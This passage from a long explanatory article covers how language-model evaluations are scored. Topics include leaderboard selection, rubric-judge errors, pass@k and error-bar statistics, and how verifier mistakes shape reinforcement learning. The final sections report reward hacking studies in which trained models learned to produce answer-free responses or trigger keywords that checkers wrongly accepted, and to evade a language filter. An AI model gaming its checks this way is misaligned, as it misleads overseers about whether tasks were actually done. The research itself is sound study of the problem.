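How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and estimated a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread in quality between versions. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in.

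A rough calculation supports the lower figure if luck is the only factor. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would typically be rated about 14 points, or 2.25 standard errors, above the average.

But a company's versions aren't identical, and if one really does please voters more, further votes won't remove its advantage. LMArena considers this useful because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen model may suit Arena's voters without being better in general.

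The Llama 4 case gave some support to that worry. The Arena team said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team then added the publicly available version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it also means that a gap of four places on the leaderboard can mean nothing. A lead of 17 points corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons. (Neither side was neutral, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.)

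Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several versions of a model in private and withdraw them. If a company tests a model before release, the model's score now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. That deals with ratings that are high by luck, but a company can still pick the version that voters like best.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

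A rubric leaves less to the judge's taste, but the judge must still decide whether a response meets each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave responses too much credit. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met, and 4.4% wrongly marked one as unmet. Both figures are shares of all verdicts. The false positive rate is a share of only the criteria that the response failed to meet, so it must be higher than 19.8%. The three leading models aren't a perfect standard either, since Kohli's results suggest they may share some mistakes.

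The generous errors that Mahmoud and colleagues examined fell into three groups of similar size. The judge might give credit when a criterion required two things and the response contained only one. It might infer a point that the response never stated. Or it might accept something related to the criterion but different from it. For the burn rubric, for example, it might accept "see a doctor if you're worried" as an explanation of when to see one.

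*RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual criteria. GPT-4o, which is often used as a judge, scored only 55.97% on the hard ones, where guessing would average 50%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best of 18 judges reached 84.81%. Judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of the whole list, and when they explained their reasoning. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges assess the whole list at once, so some of the errors they found might have been avoidable.

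A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to score well on medical rubrics, using the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then had the three leading models compare its responses with the original model's. With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges found the trained model's responses more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

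The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for things a response should include, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The judges without a rubric could have been biased too, but model judges usually favour longer answers, which would not explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

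The source of the criteria also matters. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that the models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics drew on a reference answer and 32.0 when they were written without one. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the higher score doesn't show that the model was better in every respect. But it does suggest that a trusted answer is useful even for questions with no single correct response.

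### The judgement inside a verifier

People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. In GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A program that checked only the figures would have missed the squares, though a client would probably have sent the report back. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they eliminated it by giving the model new instructions. The experts who graded the work also considered structure, relevance and appearance, which matter in professional work but are hard to turn into tests.

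Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two experienced lawyers may want different things from the same memo, and a single correct verdict would hide that. People agree much more when the question is narrow. When Li and colleagues asked annotators whether a response matched a reference answer, their agreement was between 0.88 and 0.92. That isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 71%, because the measures differ, but one would expect higher agreement on the narrower question.

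Verifiers depend on human judgement too. Someone decided that 0.5 should count as 1/2, that an error of 0.01% is acceptable, that a correct final answer is enough, and that competition problems are worth measuring.

With a verifier, people make most of these decisions before they see a model's output and apply them to every model. This prevents a grader from favouring a familiar style or a famous name. But one bad decision can also affect every model in the same way, as when the pylint tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. An expert reading those patches could have seen that the name didn't matter.

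## How do verdicts become a score, and how large is its error?

An evaluation produces a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each question and a column for each attempt. Researchers reduce this grid to a single number in several ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a model attempts three questions ten times each:

| Question | Correct attempts | pass@1 | Majority vote | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
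| A | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | Right | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | Depends on the wrong answers | 0.917 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | Wrong | 0.00 |
| Score | | 43.3% | 33.3% or 66.7% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct. One run through the questions gives a rough estimate, and averaging over repeated runs gives a better one. Papers call the average over ten runs avg@10.

Majority voting takes the most common final answer among several attempts and checks only that one. On question B, the three correct attempts win the vote if the seven wrong ones all give different answers, but lose if four of the seven agree. The score shows how well the model would do for someone who can ask repeatedly but has no answer key. Majority voting works for numbers and short formulas but not for programs, since two correct programs are rarely identical.

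Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is useful if a test suite or proof checker can then pick out the correct attempt. In the paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen and colleagues reported that a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each and 77.5% within 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program that the model rated most probable out of the 100, without running the tests, the figure was 44.5%. A user without tests who chose this way would have got less than a fifth of the improvement.

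### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@5 is to make five attempts at each question and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would have contained a success. There are C(n, k) such sets, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures, so

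pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For question B, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. With fewer than k failures, every set of k attempts contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts in a given set fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of sets in which every attempt fails is therefore also (1 − p)^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives the true pass@k.

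A shortcut is to estimate p as 3/10 and calculate 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 0.832 instead of 0.917. This method underestimates pass@5 on average. Suppose p is 0.3, so the true pass@5 is 0.832. Some batches of ten attempts will contain one success and others five, so the estimates will vary. Over many batches, the unbiased estimates average 0.832, while the shortcut averages only 0.760. The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve just because someone sampled it more often. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

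The best temperature also depends on k. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token (a word fragment) is. One small Codex model had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, since a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, and a large varied set is more likely to include a success. A table that lists both measures may therefore describe the same model at two different temperatures.

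### Luck in the attempts and luck in the questions

A model's score would change if it attempted the same questions again. It would also change if the test's designers had picked other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For one attempt at each of n questions and a score of p, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

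√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points on a 30-question test, the size of one year's AIME set, and 2.2 points on a 500-question test. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 32% to 68% on the smaller test and from 46% to 54% on the larger one.

These figures include both kinds of luck. Repeated runs reduce only the luck in the attempts. With K runs, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

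(variance between questions + average variance between attempts / K) / n

Miller works through a case in which the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, so the model almost always fails some, almost always solves others, and has every chance in between. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between attempts 1/6, which gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

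| Runs | 30 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Averaging ten runs reduces the error by more than a third compared with one run, but increasing the number of runs from 10 to 64 reduces it very little further. A single run on 500 questions gives a more precise score than any number of runs on 30 questions.

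Some evaluators measure only how much the score varies from run to run. That is enough if only those specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability, and criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for leaving out the variation due to the choice of tasks. This omission matters because Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks.

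Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. The scores look stable because the model nearly always repeats its answer. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, the model would be right every time on half the questions and wrong every time on the other half. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 30 questions is still 9.1 points, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

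The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, contains the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points for one model when treating all 2,500 items as separate, and 1.62 when grouping the translations of each question. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

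The standard error formula is unreliable on small tests when the score is near 0% or 100%. A model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error of zero, although a model with a true score of 90% would solve all 30 about 4% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose model A solves 250 of 500 questions and model B solves 265, a gap of three percentage points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

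Now suppose the results for each question show that B solved 35 questions that A missed, and A solved 20 that B missed. They did equally well on the other 445, so those questions give no evidence about which is better. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.5 points, so the gap is now about twice its standard error, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Few pairs of models agree that closely. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on most tests, the gap between two models has about the same standard error as either model's score when each model attempts each question once. When scores are near 50%, a gap must therefore be at least 4.4 points to be significant on a 500-question test, and about 18 points on a 30-question test. Without pairing, the thresholds would be 6.2 and 25 points.

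Pairing and repeated runs work especially well together, because pairing removes much of the luck in the questions and averaging over runs removes luck in the attempts. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must score 11 points apart to differ significantly in an ordinary comparison. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing requires no extra runs, but it does require each model's result on every question, not just a published average.

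### Twenty runs of nine models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this noise matters in practice. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on 30 problems from AIME 2024, 40 from another American competition (AMC 2023) and 500 from MATH. They ran each model on each test 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's "random" choices.

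Scores varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed, with the largest variation on the two small tests. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but they are probably closer to the gap between high and low runs. On 30 independent questions, chance variation between attempts can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the paper's results table mostly lists standard deviations of 3 to 8 points for AIME 2024. Either way, averaging ten runs made results much steadier, and the paper recommends at least that many for small tests.

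Settings that papers often treat as minor details also changed the scores:

- Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results.
- Varying top_p, which limits the model to its most probable tokens, moved accuracy by up to 8 points.
- Lower limits on the length of a response cut models off before they finished, and accuracy fell.
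- Leaving out the chat template, the standard formatting that a model saw around questions in training, lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.
- Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model but changed another's AIME score from 22.2% to 17.7%, based on three seeds.

The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because with ten runs per cluster and the run-to-run variation in the paper's table, average scores from five identical clusters would typically differ by three to six points.

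Hardware does affect scores, though. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied between hardware set-ups even when the model always took the most probable token, especially on harder programming problems. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites differences of up to nine points for one seven-billion-parameter model. Software that keeps the order of additions constant prevents this, but reduces the speed of the main calculation by about 20%.

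Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions. Several teams had started from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, and reported gains from further reinforcement learning. These are some of the retested scores, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
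| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but in the retest its models did not significantly outperform the starting model. The researchers concluded that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the benchmarks. They also argued that the improvements on AIME 2024 all fell within the range of the starting model's runs.

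That last comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error from random variation between attempts, so the model is probably better on those 30 problems. But its lead on AIME 2025 is only 1.7 points, so the ten runs don't show that the improvement carries over to another set of problems. A gap within the noise doesn't prove that a method doesn't work either, since 30 questions are too few to detect a real gain of three points.

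Other gains were large enough to stand out. OpenThinker, which was trained on a stronger model's written-out solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, up from 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

The warning has been slow to change what people publish. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, still remind readers that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise, and on AIME three points is less than one question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for calculating error bars, notes that most of the literature reports scores without them. Even the published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, so the true errors would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

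### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k for ranking models. For each question, its method initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities using the verdicts. After c correct attempts out of n, the estimated success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so for question B it is 4/12, or 0.333. The score is the average of these estimates over all questions. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

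When every model gets the same number of attempts, this method always ranks them the same way as plain average accuracy. Its main benefit is the interval, which stays sensible on small samples where Miller's formula can fail. The score can mislead when there are few attempts, because a model that gets everything right in one run receives only 66.7%.

Hariri and colleagues ran models 80 times on each of four sets of competition problems and measured how many runs it took for a ranking of 11 models to settle. On one set, the Bayesian ranking settled after an average of 27 runs, and the ranking from the best version of pass@k settled after 49. On another set, the averages were 44 and 70. On AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking had not settled after 80 runs. When the researchers treated models as tied unless the evidence showed a difference between them, 20 models shared 11 ranks on that test.

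The comparison favours their method because it defines the "correct" ranking as the one by average accuracy over all 80 runs. Pass@k measures something different, so it is expected to take longer to reach that ranking. The intervals cover only random variation between attempts on these questions. The results still support ranking models by average accuracy and reserving pass@k for cases where the chance of at least one success is what matters.

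### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

More questions and more runs can't remove errors made by the verifier. If a model's true score is t, the verifier sees correct answers a share t of the time and accepts all of them except the false negatives. It sees wrong answers the rest of the time and accepts only the false positives:

observed score = t × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate

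Rearranging this gives

observed score = false positive rate + J × t

where J is one minus both error rates. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about correctness.

If J and the false positive rate are the same for every model, the ranking is safe and the gaps between models shrink by a factor of J. But the rates can differ, for instance because one model writes its answers in notation that the checker can't read. These illustrative figures show what can happen:

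| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 14% |
| J | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Observed score | 76.2% | 73.3% |

Model B is five points better but scores about three points lower. With enough questions, the standard errors would become tiny and the wrong ranking would look certain.

Whether the observed score is too high or too low depends on the model's true score as well as the verifier. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true score equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The observed score is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it. For the checker grading model B, the point is 1/15, or about 7%, so the observed score is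 too low for almost any useful model. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the point is 75%, so models with a true score below 75% look better than they are.

Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting the false positive rate from the measured score and dividing the result by J. For model A, this gives (0.762 − 0.01)/0.94, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

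People have to estimate the error rates by checking a sample of verdicts by hand, which adds uncertainty. Suppose model A's score comes from 500 questions, and the error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. According to the formula that Lee and colleagues use, the correction raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.8 points. The correction is worthwhile here because it removes an error of 3.8 points, but it would not be if the verifier were nearly perfect.

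Error rates measured on one model's answers can give a misleading correction for another model's score. With model A's rates, model B's corrected score would be 76.9%, still below A's 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. Language models judged the answers of two smaller models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch, so answer checkers with a J near 0.9 are much less vulnerable. Fiedler still recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

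### What a published score should come with

The word "accuracy" can describe very different procedures. When Hochlehnert and colleagues compared how the developers of 21 open models had tested them on AIME 2024, the number of attempts ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the maximum response length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. To reproduce a score, a reader needs at least the following:

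| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the benchmark | Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's score by about ten points |
| Attempts per question, and how they become one score | The same verdicts gave 43.3% and 63.9% in the opening example |
| Prompt, temperature and top_p | Temperature alone moved some scores by up to 15 points |
| Token and time limits, and the treatment of unfinished responses | Most graders count an unfinished response as wrong |
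| Tools and internet access | Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor restricted its access |
| Verifier, with its version, configuration and known error rates | Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the answers that both judged |
| Hardware, numerical precision and evaluation software | Rounding differences can change an answer even at temperature zero |
| Number of questions, the standard error and what it includes | Run-to-run variation leaves out the luck in the questions |

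Outsiders who test a company's model over the internet often can't find out what hardware it runs on, and the company may change the model later. Publishing the full responses and the verdict on each question partly solves this problem, because other researchers can then grade the same responses with a better checker, make a paired comparison with a new model, or calculate pass@k without rerunning the original model.

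## What changes when the verifier also supplies the training reward?

When a verifier is used only to evaluate a model, a wrong verdict affects only the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verdict also changes the model, so training can strengthen whatever the verifier wrongly accepts and weaken whatever it wrongly rejects.

### One step of training

DeepSeek-R1 learned by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and many later models use it or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it as four steps:

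1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The software works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the third step is

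advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers the coin question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Now suppose one of the two correct answers is "0.5" and the verifier fails to match it with 1/2:

| | Verifier accepts both correct answers | Verifier misses one |
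|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Second correct answer | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Training now penalizes the second correct answer as much as the wrong ones, making the whole response less likely, including the sound reasoning that led to 0.5. If the verifier had rejected both correct answers, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. A false positive reinforces a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts both correct answers and one wrong one, all three have an advantage of +1.29.

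### How much signal gets through

Over many groups, mistakes like these partly cancel. Suppose a share t of the answers is correct and the verifier's error rates are constant. A correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference is J, which is one minus both error rates. The mean reward of a large group is the false positive rate plus J × t, the same formula as for an observed benchmark score. Subtracting that mean gives

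correct answers: J × (1 − t)

wrong answers: −J × t

The false positive rate no longer appears on its own, because it raises the mean by as much as it raises each answer's expected reward. The remaining signal is a perfect verifier's signal multiplied by J. Before the division by the standard deviation, a perfect verifier in the coin example, where t is 0.25, gives correct answers +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. A verifier with 14% false negatives and 1% false positives has a J of 0.85 and gives +0.64 and −0.21. The gap between correct and wrong answers is 15% smaller than with a perfect verifier before the division, and 12% smaller after it.

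Rad and colleagues show that if J is positive, the share of correct answers rises and, with unlimited training, approaches 100%. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts, and it did go from improving to getting worse when J fell below zero.

Verifier errors still slow training. According to the same theory, doubling the length of a long training run cuts the model's remaining errors to about a quarter if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only to about half if there are any false negatives. Real runs also stop long before the limit. In the Python experiment, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 with accurate verdicts. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most verifier errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

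### One check with three jobs

During training, a team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later picks one to keep. The same verifier can supply the reward, help choose the checkpoint, and produce the published score.

Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers that share some feature. Training makes the feature more common, so the reward rises. The checkpoint with the highest score is likely to be one where the feature is very common, and its published score then includes the same false positives. Because the training reward, the checkpoint score and the published score all contain the same error, their agreement is not evidence that the model improved. Verifier errors therefore matter more in RLVR than in ordinary testing, where regrading the same answers can later correct a faulty score.

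### A more accurate checker that trained a worse model

Huang and colleagues tested how the choice of checker affects training. In their study, described earlier, rule-based checkers had precision above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86% and was below 60% on general science questions. Recall also fell as the models being graded got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match.

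A natural remedy is a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecks whatever the rules reject, as with TinyV. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B using several checkers as the reward. Before training, it averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. One hybrid used a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same small model after they had trained it to check answers better.

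| Checker used as the reward | Precision and recall on answers the rules rejected | Best average score | Did the model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Not applicable | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then a general small model | 68% and 49% | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the specially trained small model | 73% and 62% | 55.6% | Yes |

Training with the first hybrid gained 2.3 points over training with the rules alone and took 25.7% longer. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly inflates them all, but the hybrid also did better than the rules on two other training sets. On the science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, it led by 3.6 points.

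The specially trained checker did better on both measures when tested on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 rounds of training, the reward it gave surged while the share of correct answers fell steeply, according to GPT-4o, which graded 1,000 new answers at each checkpoint. The model had learned to produce certain responses that the checker accepted even though they contained no real answer. Anyone choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have chosen one from after the surge.

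A fixed set of answers contains the mistakes that models made up to the time it was collected. Training produces new mistakes and reinforces any that the checker accepts. Gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 types of deceptive response on a range of checkers. Checkers that write out reasoning before their verdict were often fooled, including the small general model that had caused no trouble in training. Perhaps the model being trained was too weak to find that checker's flaws. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, was fooled far less often. When the researchers used a three-billion-parameter version of xVerify to supply the reward, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

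### Verdicts wrong at random

Other experiments make verifiers look much less important. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of them, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right.

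The formula for J makes this less strange. With 40% false positives and 40% false negatives, J is 0.2, so the signal is weak but points the right way. At 50%, J is zero, and training failed as the theory predicts. (Lv and colleagues used an older method, PPO, instead of GRPO, so the derivation above doesn't apply exactly.)

But MATH-500 is a poor test of what Qwen learns from the verdicts it receives. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases that often accompany careful reasoning. The model reached 70.2% before its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Even random rewards can raise the scores of some Qwen models. So a score of 72.0% is weak evidence of how well the model coped with false verdicts.

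In other experiments, training tolerated fewer verifier errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing verdicts on single answers, instead of whole questions, does little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% by whole groups lowered them by less than two.

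Wrong answer keys may also do more harm than random noise. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, which the model is likely to repeat. A model trained with every key replaced scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys. According to a summary of this work published by the investment firm Bridgewater, earlier results were more encouraging because the noise was contaminated: many of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Zhu and Kang also had to deal with this problem, as 16.4% of the wrong answers they had collected turned out to be correct when they rechecked them.

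### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random verifier errors have no pattern for a model to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied verifier errors that follow a pattern. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answers are easy to compute, so they could plant a specific fault in the verifier and still track the models' true accuracy.

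| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one, on either side | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one, but on one side only | Worse than accepting them on both sides |
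| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything naming a certain programming language | Falls almost to zero |

The models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo learned to produce output that the language detector misclassified. The false negative rate began near 100% but fell quickly, so the high initial error rate did only temporary harm.

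With the verifier that accepted near misses, however, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. By then nearly every answer received a reward of 1, so the rewards within a group no longer differed and the model had nothing more to learn from.

The two keywords show why some false positives are much worse than others. The models adopted the style of writing that goes with each keyword, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. The polite opening usually came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, and according to Gupta and Joshi accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The name of the programming language came with code whose output the model made up, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.

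Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would assign to the answers containing the trigger. In the earlier group of eight, if one correct answer and one wrong answer contained the trigger, its conditional advantage would be (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or +0.58. If three wrong answers contained it, the value would be −0.58. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out before doing any damage.

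J can't predict these outcomes. With the keyword faults, the verifier still accepts every correct answer, so J never falls below zero and the theory of random errors predicts no collapse. That theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. But here, wrong answers with the keyword always pass, and training can make them more common until they replace the correct ones.

The error rate at the start can't predict them either. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lets through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, yet the result was worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to aim too high or too low, whereas a two-sided rule still rewards aiming at the right answer.

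These faults are artificial, and both the models and the task are simple. The experiment shows that a low error rate can precede a collapse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real verifiers.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied how a real fault in a verifier affects training. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and many wrong programs pass them. EvalPlus adds about 105 more per problem. In each of five pairs of 400-step runs, Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, using the same 250 problems and settings. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance and scored both versions on new problems with the extra tests.

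The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the new problems, however, the model trained with the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. If anything, the design favoured that model, because its reward had come from the same kind of tests. Two other families of small models gave similar results.

The wrong programs that earned rewards looked like honest attempts. They were about as common in the first training steps as in the last, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same faults, so training had apparently not taught the model to seek out weak tests. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. Strict tests can be faulty too, so relying on the extra tests alone would have overstated how many rewarded programs were wrong.

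Someone who looked only at the training reward would still have overestimated the model's accuracy by about eight points. They could have seen this risk before training with a check that takes little compute. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with more of these programs tended to produce more false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

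The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. A stronger model trained for longer might find weaknesses in the tests that these models did not.

### The pattern in 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives cause plateaus or collapse when the model can find what triggers them and reliably produce it. Errors that the model can't reliably trigger, such as those in MBPP's tests, tend to do limited or gradual damage.

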